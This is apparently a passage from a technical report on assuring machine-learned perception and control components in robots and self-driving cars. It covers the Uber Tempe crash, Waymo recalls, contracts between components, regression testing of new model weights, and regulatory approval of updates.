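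The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. By the time the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision, and in such cases it was designed only to slow gradually and sound a warning. It was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit the pedestrian. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

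Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was roughly 50 metres from the woman when the lidar first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking, so it could have stopped in time if the software had predicted her path correctly and braked at once. The one-second delay used up almost 20 metres, which left too little distance to stop.

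This was partly a component failure, since the classifier was wrong throughout. A classification test would have exposed the problem, but the system would have passed a test of whether its sensors located the object correctly. The wrong label also did much more damage than it needed to, because the prediction software lost information when the label changed. An object moving into the car's lane is a reason to brake whether it is a bicycle or a pedestrian.

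Two of Uber's later changes dealt with what happened after classification. The software now kept an object's history when its class changed, and the car could brake as hard as its limits allowed even when braking could only reduce the force of the collision. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told investigators its new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about a scene it already knew, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle another unusual pedestrian.

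The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking without fully replacing it and, according to Fortune, had cut the operators in each car from two to one, less than five months before the crash. A safety case for the classifier would not have covered these decisions.

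### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 automated driving systems because on faster roads they might slow but not stop for a flooded lane.

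A test of flood detection would have counted this encounter as a success. The filing's section on the cause is blank, so an outsider cannot tell whether the designers never required the vehicle to stop or the planning software failed to meet that requirement. There may also have been a reason to keep moving, since a car that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind and the vehicle had classified the water only as potentially impassable. The designers have to weigh the risk of a rear-end collision against the risk of losing control in the water, and a requirement on the detector alone cannot determine which risk to accept.

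Waymo's interim remedy did not change the detector either. On the day of the incident, the company restricted where and when its vehicles could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

In a SACE argument, the flooded road would belong to the branch on operation outside the defined context. The developer has to show that the vehicle detects when it is leaving that context and then follows a strategy that minimises risk. The Waymo vehicle detected the danger but did not respond strongly enough.

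### Leveson's case for starting with the system

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety emerges from how the parts of a system interact with each other, with people and with the organisation in charge, so nobody can determine whether a part is safe by examining it alone. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its software most likely treated the jolt of the legs unfolding as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still well above the ground. The legs and the software both did what their designers intended, but the designers had not considered how one would affect the other.

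SCSWG's *Guidance on the Through-Life Assurance of Engineered Complex Systems* (2026) similarly warns that complex systems show behaviours that engineers cannot explain by examining individual components, and that traditional techniques are therefore inadequate.

Analysts using STPA, Leveson's method, start with the commands that control a system and identify how each could lead to harm. A command might be missing, given when it is dangerous, given too early or too late, or applied for the wrong length of time. The missing command was to brake hard in Tempe, when braking could still have helped, and to stop on the flooded road. For a walking humanoid, a command to cut the power can be dangerous because the robot falls over.

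The method is good at finding such scenarios before anyone builds the robot. It is less useful to a supplier who wants to know how often a detector may miss people, because it lists dangerous situations without giving failure rates.

### From a hazard to a detector requirement

In *The missing link* (2021), Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues observed that safety cases for automated driving state requirements for the whole vehicle, while new proposals for learned perception state them for the component, with no argument connecting the two. They proposed a template for this argument. Engineers start with the rate of harm they can accept, identify the patterns of misperception that would cause it, and limit how often the detector may produce each pattern.

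For the warehouse robot, the dangerous pattern is five misses in a row. At 20 approaches an hour, PL d allows this pattern in at most one approach in 20 million. Although the two detectors had the same score, only the one with independent misses meets this limit, with a rate 500 times lower than allowed. The rate for the detector with fully correlated misses is 200,000 times higher than allowed.

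Based on the calculation, testers should count runs of misses instead of frames, but they would still need 60 million approaches without such a run. The requirement also depends on the robot. If the manufacturer fits a faster motor, three misses in a row may be enough to cause a collision, and the old test results would be for the wrong length of run.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, also started with a hazard, a self-parking car colliding with a pedestrian hidden by other objects. They broke the accident down with a fault tree, a diagram of the events that have to combine to cause it, and listed the operating conditions that affect each event. Rain, fog and the angle of the sun affect detection, a wet or snowy surface affects braking, and speed affects both.

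This kind of analysis can reveal connections that separate tests would miss. Rain can hide a pedestrian from the camera and lengthen the stopping distance at the same time. If one team tests the detector in the rain on a stationary car and another tests the brakes on a wet track with a visible target, both components might pass even though the car would hit someone in a downpour.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance then used simulated drives to learn the limits within which the car is safe. A person needs to check the rules they published. In certain lighting, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. A car should not become safe again by going faster, so the result probably reflects gaps in the simulated data.

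### What component arguments are good for

Component arguments are still useful. A company that sells six robot models with the same detector would rather collect 60 million encounters once than six times. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) describes robots and similar machines as assemblies of varied components that usually each have their own safety arguments. This is hard to avoid, because robot makers buy their scanners, motors and safety controllers from suppliers who already have to justify them to other customers.

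Suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep the arguments separate, since they may not want to hand over their training data or weights. A component argument lets a robot maker rely on a detector without seeing either. The robot maker needs only the requirements, the assumptions and enough evidence that the supplier met the requirements.

Separate components also make it easier to find a fault. After a near miss, an engineer can compare the detector's log with the video. If the detector reported the worker in time, the problem must be further along, in the planner or the brakes. The Tempe investigators could reconstruct the crash in such detail because the car had recorded its classifications and predicted paths separately.

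A clear boundary can also limit how much needs new approval after a change. If a manufacturer fits stronger brakes and the detector's assumptions still hold, the evidence for the detector remains valid, but the manufacturer has to redo the stopping tests and the parts of the system argument that rely on them.

The main danger is that a buyer relies on the claim and ignores the assumptions. AMLAS (Hawkins et al.) includes an example requirement that training images come from a sensor position like the one on the vehicle. A detector trained with a camera at shoulder height has mostly seen heads and torsos. If a robot maker mounts the same detector 30 centimetres above the floor, it will mostly see legs, and its certificate will not cover the task it now performs.

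### Contracts between components

Engineers can make these assumptions easier to check by writing them as contracts. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees when those assumptions hold. Components are compatible if each one's guarantees cover the assumptions of the components that depend on it.

For the warehouse robot, the detector's contract might assume at least 100 lux of light and a clean lens, and guarantee that the detector will report anyone who comes within 2.5 metres, at most half a second later. The stopping system's contract assumes that this half-second starts while the person is at least 2.23 metres away, the separation distance calculated earlier for a robot driving at 1 m/s. Since 2.5 is more than 2.23, the contracts fit. If the operator raises the speed to 1.5 m/s with the same brakes, the required distance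 grows to about 2.9 metres and the contracts no longer fit, even though the detector has not changed. An engineer can see this on paper before the robot moves.

A guarantee that a detector will report every person is unrealistic, so a contract for a learned component must include a failure rate. If the robot needs both the detector and the brakes to work in order to stop, the engineer can add their two rates. With at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour each, the pair stays within PL d whether or not their failures are connected.

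Backup components are harder to assess. If two detectors watch the same aisle, their combined reliability depends on how often both miss the same object, which neither detector's contract can guarantee. The development process that SACE builds on therefore includes a search for common causes of failure at every level.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) call for contracts for learned components to cover much more than the output format. A perception component that reports a pedestrian should also provide its evidence, its uncertainty, the time and place for which the report is valid, and the conditions under which it is reliable. When its assumptions fail, it should report "unknown" instead of guessing. They add that writing such a contract does not prove that the component fulfils it.

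The Tempe crash suggests that their proposal would help, but only if the other components respond sensibly. The prediction software needed an object's class to stay the same long enough to build up a history, and the classifier kept changing it. A written contract could have exposed the mismatch if someone had thought to include stability. But Uber's system already had a category for unknown objects and assumed that they were stationary, so classifying an object as unknown was at least as dangerous as guessing its class wrongly.

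The right response to uncertainty depends on the system. SMIRK includes a second network that checks whether an image resembles the training data. If the image looks unfamiliar, the car does not brake, because the designers wanted to prevent needless braking. The car could therefore fail to brake for an unusual-looking pedestrian even after the detector had found her. For a slow warehouse robot on wheels, an unfamiliar image would be a good reason to stop. The same monitor could meet the same contract in both machines but need to have opposite effects.

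Some assumptions are also much easier to check than others. A light meter can measure whether an aisle has 100 lux, but no instrument can measure whether the scene contains only the kinds of people the detector can recognise. A contract that states this assumption is accurate, but the robot cannot detect when the assumption fails.

### When one policy runs from image to action

The grasping policy has no internal interface for which an engineer could write a contract. For example, an engineer cannot require it to report a person within half a second, because it has no output that reports people.

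Engineers can still write contracts for the policy's inputs and outputs. The input contract can specify the camera position, the lighting and the types of goods. The output contract can set limits on speed, force and reach, which a safety-rated monitor enforces. The output contract is more valuable because it holds regardless of what the policy does, though it does not cover dangers that conventional sensors cannot measure, such as a blade in the gripper.

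Zheng and colleagues propose restoring the internal boundary. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many instruction-following policies, would help build an explicit description of the scene rather than control the machine directly. The description would include the objects, their positions and how they relate to each other. Separate software could then check it, and a Simplex architecture would provide the backup controller.

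This makes the robot much easier to analyse, but it loses some of the advantages of end-to-end policies. An end-to-end policy can learn to handle a torn bag or a half-open flap without anyone defining them, whereas a planner that relies on an explicit description cannot account for anything the description leaves out. The proposal is more a recommendation to build a different kind of robot than a way to assure the policies companies use now.

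A compromise would be to train the policy to output both its movements and a list of the people it sees. Testers could compare the list with the people actually present, as they would for a detector. But nothing guarantees that the policy uses the list to choose its movements, so it might list a worker correctly and still swing the arm at her. Testers would still have to test the movements to measure how often this happened.

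Without an internal boundary, the safety argument for the component becomes harder to separate from the argument for the whole system. AMLAS was written mainly for models trained on labelled data, particularly classifiers, whose outputs can be judged right or wrong without considering the rest of the system. The natural safety requirement for a policy is that it should not move the arm into anyone, which already concerns a hazard. Whether the policy meets it depends on the arm's weight, the gripper, the brakes and how people behave nearby, so evidence collected on one robot is difficult to reuse on another. After an accident, the log contains images and motor commands but no record of what the policy had recognised.

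*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a further problem. Traditional safety cases break a claim about a system into claims about components whose behaviour engineers understand well, and these cases stay valid until the next design change. A company that builds on another firm's AI model may not control when that change happens, because the supplier can update the model without notice. A robot maker can prevent this by storing a fixed copy of the weights on the robot. When the maker installs a new policy, the contract for the speed and reach limits can stay the same, but the maker has to collect most of the evidence about the policy's behaviour again.

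## What must be checked when a part or a model is replaced in the field?

A robot with a new relay should behave exactly as it did before the repair. Learned components make this harder to guarantee, because they learned from images taken by a camera in a certain position and from the movements of a certain arm and gripper. A repair can change any of these even when the weights stay the same. Installing new weights can change the robot's response to any scene.

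### Grippers, cameras and hot joints

Changing the gripper causes some of the largest measured losses in performance. Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action*, tested eight publicly available policies on simulated pick-and-place tasks and then changed the robot's hardware. With the original gripper, X-VLA succeeded 95% of the time and π0.5 90%. With other grippers, their success rates fell to 2% and 0%. GR00T N1.7 handled the change best, but its success rate fell from 90% to 35%.

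They also rotated the coordinate frame in which the arm interprets its commands by 45 or 90 degrees, so that a command to move forward sent the arm diagonally or sideways. X-VLA then succeeded 45% of the time, and none of the others exceeded 2%. These changes are much larger than those in an ordinary repair, where the technician fits the same model of gripper and might leave a joint misaligned by a degree. The results show what the policies are sensitive to, but not how much a like-for-like replacement would lower their success rate.

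The results for cameras differ widely. Several of the eight policies still did well with a moved camera or a different lens, as long as the gripper and the frame stayed the same. But in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) moved the camera that watches the scene, and the success rate of π0.5 fell from 91% to 17%. They had blanked out the camera on the robot's wrist, so the policy had no second view. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 had four views and lost only 16 percentage points at unfamiliar camera positions. The extra cameras probably explain much of the difference, though the tests also moved the cameras by different amounts.

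Even a small camera displacement can matter if the policy relies on a recorded camera position. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a policy whose success rate fell from 98% to 64% when the recorded position was wrong by one centimetre and five degrees. A cleaner could easily knock a camera that far. In the simulated tests of *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), X-VLA did 11 to 22 points worse when the camera had moved before the task began than when it moved partway through. Repairs normally create the harder case because technicians work between tasks.

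Some changes reverse when the robot cools down. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, had a small real arm try to lift an object 20 times in each condition. It succeeded every time when cool, 75% of the time with a shoulder joint above 50°C, and 70% of the time with the wrist hot as well. Adding a small network that adjusts the policy's commands based on each joint's temperature, current and voltage raised success to 85% in both hot conditions, a gain of only two or three successes in 20. In simulation, *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) also found that a policy did better with information about the condition of its joints than with training on worn joints alone.

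Such corrections could make maintenance harder, because a robot that compensates for a failing joint may keep working normally until the joint is about to break. The maintenance team would need to track the size of the corrections as well as the success rate.

A technician may also change something that nobody thought of as part of the system, for example by tidying a cable, which is harmless on a conventional arm. The learned policy in *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) failed when a cable along the robot's arm was loose instead of tied, or when someone removed a red block from the background. The engineers fitted pulleys that return the cable to the same position after each movement, and solved the background problem by cropping the images to the work area.

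### Tests after a repair

The obvious first step is to recalibrate. Hwang and colleagues built a system that recalibrates itself. It sends a small command through each channel and measures how the gripper moves, then uses images of its fingertips from several positions to locate the camera. General-purpose AI models identify the objects named in the instruction, and conventional software plans the grasp.

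With a changed gripper or frame, this system succeeded 74% of the time, compared with 21% for the best of the eight policies. The comparison is not quite even, because only the system had a depth camera. On the original hardware, the system succeeded 85% of the time, which was less than the best policies.

Recalibration helped with some changes and not others. After a 90-degree rotation of the frame, the system succeeded 19 times out of 20 with a fresh calibration and never with the old one. After a change of gripper, it did about as well with either, succeeding 17 times with the old calibration and 15 with a fresh one. A full calibration took thousands of simulator steps, but a check for drift took about 90, so a similar check on a real robot might be quick enough to run before every shift.

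The technician can then have the robot make test picks. If a bad repair has cut the success rate to 70%, the robot has less than a 0.1% chance of completing 20 picks in a row. If the rate has only fallen from 99% to 95%, the robot has a better than one-in-three chance of completing all 20. The smaller drop shows up in the next shift's log, where 480 picks would include about 24 failures instead of five.

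A person detector that controls the emergency stop needs a stricter check after a camera replacement. The technician can place a dummy at measured distances and compare those distances with the ones the detector reports. This would reveal a tilted camera or a wrong lens setting, but not a slight difference in colour response that makes the detector worse at detecting people in dark clothing. The new camera should therefore be a model that the manufacturer has already tested with the detector's current weights.

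### Why nobody can swap out a fault in the weights

A technician can find a broken motor with a meter or by fitting a spare. The only comparable test for weights is to calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the file, and compare it with that of the approved version. A match confirms that the robot has the approved weights, but the model may still make mistakes about crouching workers. The knowledge that would need correcting is spread over millions or billions of numbers, and no manual lists their correct values.

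Ordinary program code is much easier to diagnose than learned weights. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) describes a saved robot program for placing a coffee mug. The researchers replayed it twice from the same starting point and bypassed a single stopping check in the second run. The runs were identical for the first 51 commands and results, but only the second succeeded, so the check had caused the failure. An engineer can't do the same with weights because they contain no separate check to bypass.

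A technician can find out whether a fault comes from the weights or the hardware. If one robot in a fleet starts dropping bottles while others with the same weights do not, the cause is probably in that robot or its surroundings. If they all start after an update, the weights are the most likely cause. An engineer can also run the same recorded images through the weights on the suspect robot and on a healthy one. Different outputs suggest a fault in the computer or its software. If the outputs are identical, the camera, the arm and the weights still need to be checked.

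*Physical AI* recommends repairing and recalibrating a loose camera mount, but considers new demonstrations or a revised policy when the robot observes a new shape of bottle cap correctly and still fails on it repeatedly. Retraining to compensate for the loose mount would teach the policy to work with a loose camera, and the policy would then fail after the next repair. To tell the two cases apart, the operator needs records of the robot's observations, its intended actions, the hardware's response, the hardware and software versions, and any human intervention.

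### Matching the new model to the robot

When the weights are at fault, engineers train a new model and the company installs it across the fleet. Before installing it, the company has to know which hardware and software each robot has. A fleet with two types of camera and two types of gripper has four combinations, and a model that works well on one may not work well on the others. The company also has to check that the model matches the software that prepares the images, since a program that swaps the red and blue channels can make a good detector fail.

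Replacing one learned component can also disrupt another. In some self-driving systems, a perception network passes its internal description of the scene to a driving policy as a long list of numbers. Updating the perception network can change how those numbers represent the scene, so the policy may no longer interpret them correctly. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) compares three remedies: retraining the later components from scratch, fine-tuning them, and "stitching", which adds a small layer to translate the new numbers into the old form. Stitching leaves the driving policy's weights unchanged, but engineers still have to test the combined system.

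Advice about the old model can also go out of date. The system in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) keeps notes on which tasks its policy handles badly and gives those tasks to other software. After a model replacement, it marks the notes as unverified, because otherwise it might never give those tasks to a new policy that can do them. Warehouse staff may also have habits based on the old model's weaknesses, such as keeping shiny bags off certain shelves.

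### Twenty failures, then ten

Suppose the new model fails in 10 of 1,000 test scenarios and the old one failed in 20. The total has halved, but a comparison of the individual scenarios gives a less comfortable picture:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeded | 972 | 8 |
| Old model failed | 18 | 2 |

Eight of the ten failures are regressions, which researchers call negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases, which is 0.8% here. Negative flips can occur even when the average improves. According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), a new model with a different architecture can make fewer errors than the old one on the same training data while getting different samples wrong. It can also lose robustness, so that it still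 recognises a worker in a clean image but no longer does after a small change to the image.

The halved total is also weaker evidence than it looks. The two models differ in 26 scenarios, and the new one does better in 18 of them. If the models were equally good, the new one would still do better in at least 18 of them about 4% of the time by chance.

Whether the update makes the robot more reliable depends on how often each scenario occurs. If the situations behind the eight new failures are each three times as common as those behind the old ones, the new model will fail 30% more often in the warehouse. Severity matters too, since 18 fewer dropped bottles do not make up for missing one person whom the old model detected. Staff may also have learned to work around the old failures but will not expect the new ones.

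A policy that chooses actions partly at random can fail a scenario it passed earlier, even if its weights have not changed. Suppose such a policy succeeds 98% of the time in every scenario, and a tester runs it twice through all 1,000. The second run will include about 20 failures in scenarios that succeeded the first time. Testers therefore need to run each scenario several times before they can call a new failure a regression.

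*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing world models, which are networks that predict what will happen next. It runs each test under several configurations and flags any test that passes in fewer of them than before. A flag is a reason to look more closely and does not prove a fault.

### Training models that regress less

A common remedy is to penalise the new model during training whenever it departs from the old one on examples that the old one got right. Another is to mix the two sets of weights, an approach studied in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). In its simplest form, each weight becomes

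mixed weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight

With α = 0 the company keeps the old model, and with α = 1 it gets the new one. The company looks for a value in between that keeps the new model's accuracy with fewer regressions. This works only if both models have the same structure and started from the same or similar pretrained weights. Otherwise, the average of two good models may be useless.

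Regressions also arise when a model has to recognise something new, for example forklifts in addition to people. The method in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) trains the new model to keep a clear distance between the old categories, because negative flips typically occur in borderline cases.

All of these methods involve a compromise, since a model that copies its predecessor too closely will also repeat its errors. They were also developed for classifiers, which give one answer per input. A grasping policy can pick up the same bottle in many ways, so a different movement is not necessarily a regression.

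Testing therefore remains necessary. *Physical AI* recommends physical trials of a revised policy on the failures that prompted the revision, on tasks that used to work, and on the normal range of conditions. Trials on the old failures show whether the fix worked, but not whether the robot can still do its earlier tasks. In *Alignment Drives Reuse*, the selected tests gave a higher score without establishing that programs that had succeeded before would still run.

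### From silent running to the whole fleet

A company can next run the new model in "shadow mode", in which it processes the same images as the old detector but doesn't control the robot. The old detector keeps protecting people or slowing the robot, and engineers review the cases where the two disagree. In a month, 1,000 robots that each work 417 hours and meet 20 people an hour have about 8 million encounters. If each detector misses one person in 10,000 and they never miss the same one, engineers have to check only about 1,700 disagreements, plus any false alarms. People whom both detectors miss cause no disagreement, so this method finds regressions much better than it finds shared blind spots.

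Shadow mode suits a grasping policy less well. The new policy might propose a different grip, but the old policy controls the arm, so the next image shows the result of the old grip and engineers never see whether the new grip would have worked. Running a second model also takes computing power, and if it slows the detector in control, the robot needs more distance to stop.

The company can then install the new model on a few robots before installing it on the rest. This quickly reveals common failures. If the new model fails 2% of its picks instead of 1%, ten robots will have about 96 failures in a shift instead of 48. A small first stage may miss rare failures, but it limits how many people are exposed to them. If the update introduces a dangerous failure that occurs once in 10,000 hours, ten robots running for a week have a 9% chance of encountering it, and 100 robots have a 62% chance.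 The full fleet would encounter it about ten times a week. The first stage should cover every hardware combination and the difficult sites, otherwise the early results will make the model look more reliable than it is.

During the trial period, the company has to monitor each skill separately. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* points out that backup routines can complete a task after the new policy has failed, so the overall success rate doesn't show the failure. Its system checks the new policy skill by skill, including skills that earlier updates added. It can reject a clearly failing policy early but waits until the end of the trial period to adopt a good one.

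If the new model does badly, the company can reinstall the old one, provided it has kept the old weights and the matching software, and technicians have not since fitted cameras that only the new weights support. Reinstalling the old model also brings back the 18 old failures. If one of them was the reason for the update, the company may also have to restrict the robot, for example by keeping it out of certain aisles. A fix may not fully solve the problem either. Waymo had further incidents after one of its fixes.

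Testing an update before release can prevent harm that a rollback would only limit. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), researchers deliberately put faulty versions into a robot's update process. Without a test before release, these versions lowered the robot's performance score by about 14.5%. The score usually recovered after one more round of training, but in one of twelve cases it had not recovered by the end of the observation period. With the test, the score did not drop. But the researchers had calibrated the test so that it was almost certain to reject the planted faults, and real regressions can be much harder to detect.

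### Does the old evidence still count?

A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, runs for about 417,000 hours a month. If the company installs a new model every month, each version runs for only that many hours before it is replaced. If no dangerous failure occurs in that time, the 3/T bound shows only that the dangerous failure rate is below about 7 per million hours, which is seven times the limit for PL d.

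Combining the months does not solve this, because the result applies only to the average of twelve models. A year without failures gives 5 million hours and an upper bound of 0.6 failures per million hours, but one of the models could have had a rate of 7 per million and still had a 5% chance of a month without failures. If that was the latest model, the people working beside it are exposed to the higher rate.

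*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* argues that reliability tests count only for the software version tested. It says a statistical model might support a claim about a new version of conventional software, but that this is probably infeasible for learned components because nobody can explain what changed inside them.

Zhao and colleagues offer a less strict method that lets an assessor state a partial belief about how the failure rates before and after a change are related. The simplest version needs no special statistics. If an assessor is 95% sure that the old model meets the limit and 90% sure that the new one is no worse, they can be at least 85% sure that the new one meets it. The old evidence therefore supports the new model only as far as someone can justify the belief that it is no worse.

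*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) later develops the idea for self-driving cars. It considers a car that drives in the same city through different seasons, and combines experience from before the change with weighted experience from after it, which reduces the new driving needed. However, a change of season is easier to reason about than a change in a model's weights, because engineers know roughly what snow does to a camera and a tyre.

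*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, "confidence bootstrapping". A company starts with a small deployment, cautiously predicts how long it will run without failure, and expands it as experience accumulates. This suits a fleet whose model weights stay the same. If the company updated the model every month, it would have to start again each time or assume that the new model is at least as good as the old one.

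Under the conservative Bayesian formula, an assessor can reach 95% confidence in PL d for the warehouse detector after one month without failure only if they were about 93% sure at the start that the new weights fail less than once in 10 million hours. The month of operation adds just two percentage points.

Such a strong belief is easiest to justify when an update provably changes nothing, such as moving the weights to a new computer that produces exactly the same output for every test image. For a real change to a detector, replaying old recordings is probably the most useful evidence. A fleet that stores five frames from each of 60 million encounters, at 100 kilobytes a frame, needs about 30 terabytes, which is affordable. Engineers can run the new detector on all of these frames and check every disagreement with the old one. They have to keep the recordings out of the training data, and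 the evidence gets weaker if they use the same set to choose between many candidate models.

Replay would work less well for a grasping policy, for the same reason as shadow mode. Evidence for the policy would have to come mainly from new trials or a simulator.

If a certified scanner controls the emergency stop, the evidence for the scanner remains valid when the learned policy changes, as long as the robot's speed, reach and stopping distance stay within the same limits. A company can also update the grasping weights every month and the detector only once a year. In the year between updates, a detector that controls the stop could collect 5 million hours, enough to meet PL d if no dangerous failure occurred.

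### Updating the safety case during use

Evidence in a safety case can go out of date even when the robot has not been updated, for example when a warehouse introduces new uniforms. UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, therefore uses safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. If a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt. Some indicators count accidents or interventions, while others give an earlier warning, such as a rise in low-confidence detections.

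Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach numbers to this process. They divide the support for each claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to one. With r observations in favour and s against:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

One example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. More uncertainty is then added by hand, because even a large test set may be unrepresentative.

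While the car drives in a simulator, the program checks what share of the nearby cones the detector misses in each frame. A period without violations gradually increases the belief. A violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. Herd and colleagues chose this rule over an ordinary Bayesian update, in which one miss after a million good frames would hardly matter. The quick reaction is useful as an alarm, but it means the result is no longer a probability comparable with a PL d limit.

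The simulator contains the true position of every cone, which a working robot doesn't have. In a warehouse, the company would have to compare the detector with the scanner or have people check a sample of images. When the company installs new weights, the accumulated belief is about the old model. The method allows indicators that update after a major software release and lets the company discount stale evidence, but the company still has to decide how much belief to keep.

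### Who has to approve new weights

The legal answer depends on the product and on what the learned component does:

| Rule | Do new weights need fresh approval? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, safety function with a notified body's certificate | Yes, if they may affect compliance | The notified body |
| EU Machinery Regulation, policy outside the safety functions | Usually not | The manufacturer, or whoever makes an unplanned change |
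| UN Regulation 156, road vehicles | Yes, if they affect properties covered by the vehicle's approval | The approval authority, after an assessment by the manufacturer |
| FDA change control plan, medical devices in the US | Not if they follow the approved plan | The FDA, in advance |
| ISO 10218-1:2025, industrial robots | The standard has no approval procedure | The manufacturer, often with a test house |

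Under the EU Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) says the concept reflects how quickly technology changes, sometimes after a product is on the market. A physical or digital change is substantial only if the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

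Monthly weight updates from the robot's manufacturer are planned, so they would normally fall outside this definition. A new grasping policy that a warehouse owner trains without the manufacturer might meet it, for example if the policy throws parcels and the robot now needs a guard linked to its stop function. Read literally, the definition might not cover new weights that detect fewer people. They increase a risk, but the remedy is better weights rather than a new guard, so the change might not count as substantial.

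That gap matters less for a detector that a notified body has certified. The manufacturer has to report any change to the approved design that may affect its compliance, and the notified body then has to approve the change as an addition to the certificate. New weights for a detector that controls the stop would almost always be such a change. Because every new set of weights may need another approval, manufacturers have a good reason to keep freezing learned safety functions, assessing them and then avoiding changes, although Sjoerd van der Zwaan of Solid Sands, a company that sells tests for software tools, argues that the regulation ends this old practice for software.

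UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for road vehicles in the countries that apply it, including EU members but not the United States. A manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. It has to record which software versions affect the vehicle's approval, check that each update is compatible with the vehicles that will receive it, and assess whether the update changes any approved property. If so, the manufacturer needs an extended or new approval before releasing the update. The vehicle must also restore the previous version or enter a safe state if an installation fails, for example because the download was interrupted. This fallback doesn't protect against new model weights that install correctly but make the vehicle drive worse.

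The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows manufacturers of medical devices to submit a predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorised in 2022. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and the risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then install new weights without another application, as long as it follows the plan and the results meet the agreed criteria. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

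This is the closest match to how learned components change. A similar plan for the warehouse detector might require no misses in 3,000 staged encounters with crouching workers, a limit on regressions, and a month in shadow mode. It would save time later, but the regulator would have to make the hard decision at the start, by accepting criteria for models that do not exist yet. A regression that the agreed tests do not cover would pass every time. The Machinery Regulation also treats planned changes more leniently, but for most machines nobody outside the company reviews the plan.

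In February 2026, the testing company SGS confirmed that a series of collaborative robots from the Chinese manufacturer Dobot met the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025. The assessment covered user authentication, protection of the robot's settings and secure software updates. Such measures can stop an attacker from installing altered weights, but weights with a valid signature may still miss more people than the previous version. The manufacturer could also include in the signed update a list of the cameras and grippers with which it tested the weights. The software could then prevent the robot from starting if a technician had fitted one that was not on the list.

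## What happened when a robotaxi fleet was repaired by software update?

Waymo repaired its robotaxis by software update in November 2025, after some had driven past stopped school buses, and again in June 2026, after some had entered freeway construction zones. Similar incidents followed both repairs. US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects, so outsiders can follow these repairs more closely than most updates to a robot fleet.

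### How an update sent cars past school buses

In every US state, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side of the bus. Waymo's defect report, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early.

The software already included features that keep a car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo, these features caused this behaviour only after the release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users intend. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the school bus's way and moved the car on. Because the regression came from two parts of the system interacting, a test of the predictions alone might not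 have revealed it.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and then drove on. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report about a similar incident in Atlanta. That month, Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour while looking into a rise in such events. Their fix makes waiting for a school bus a higher priority than getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November.

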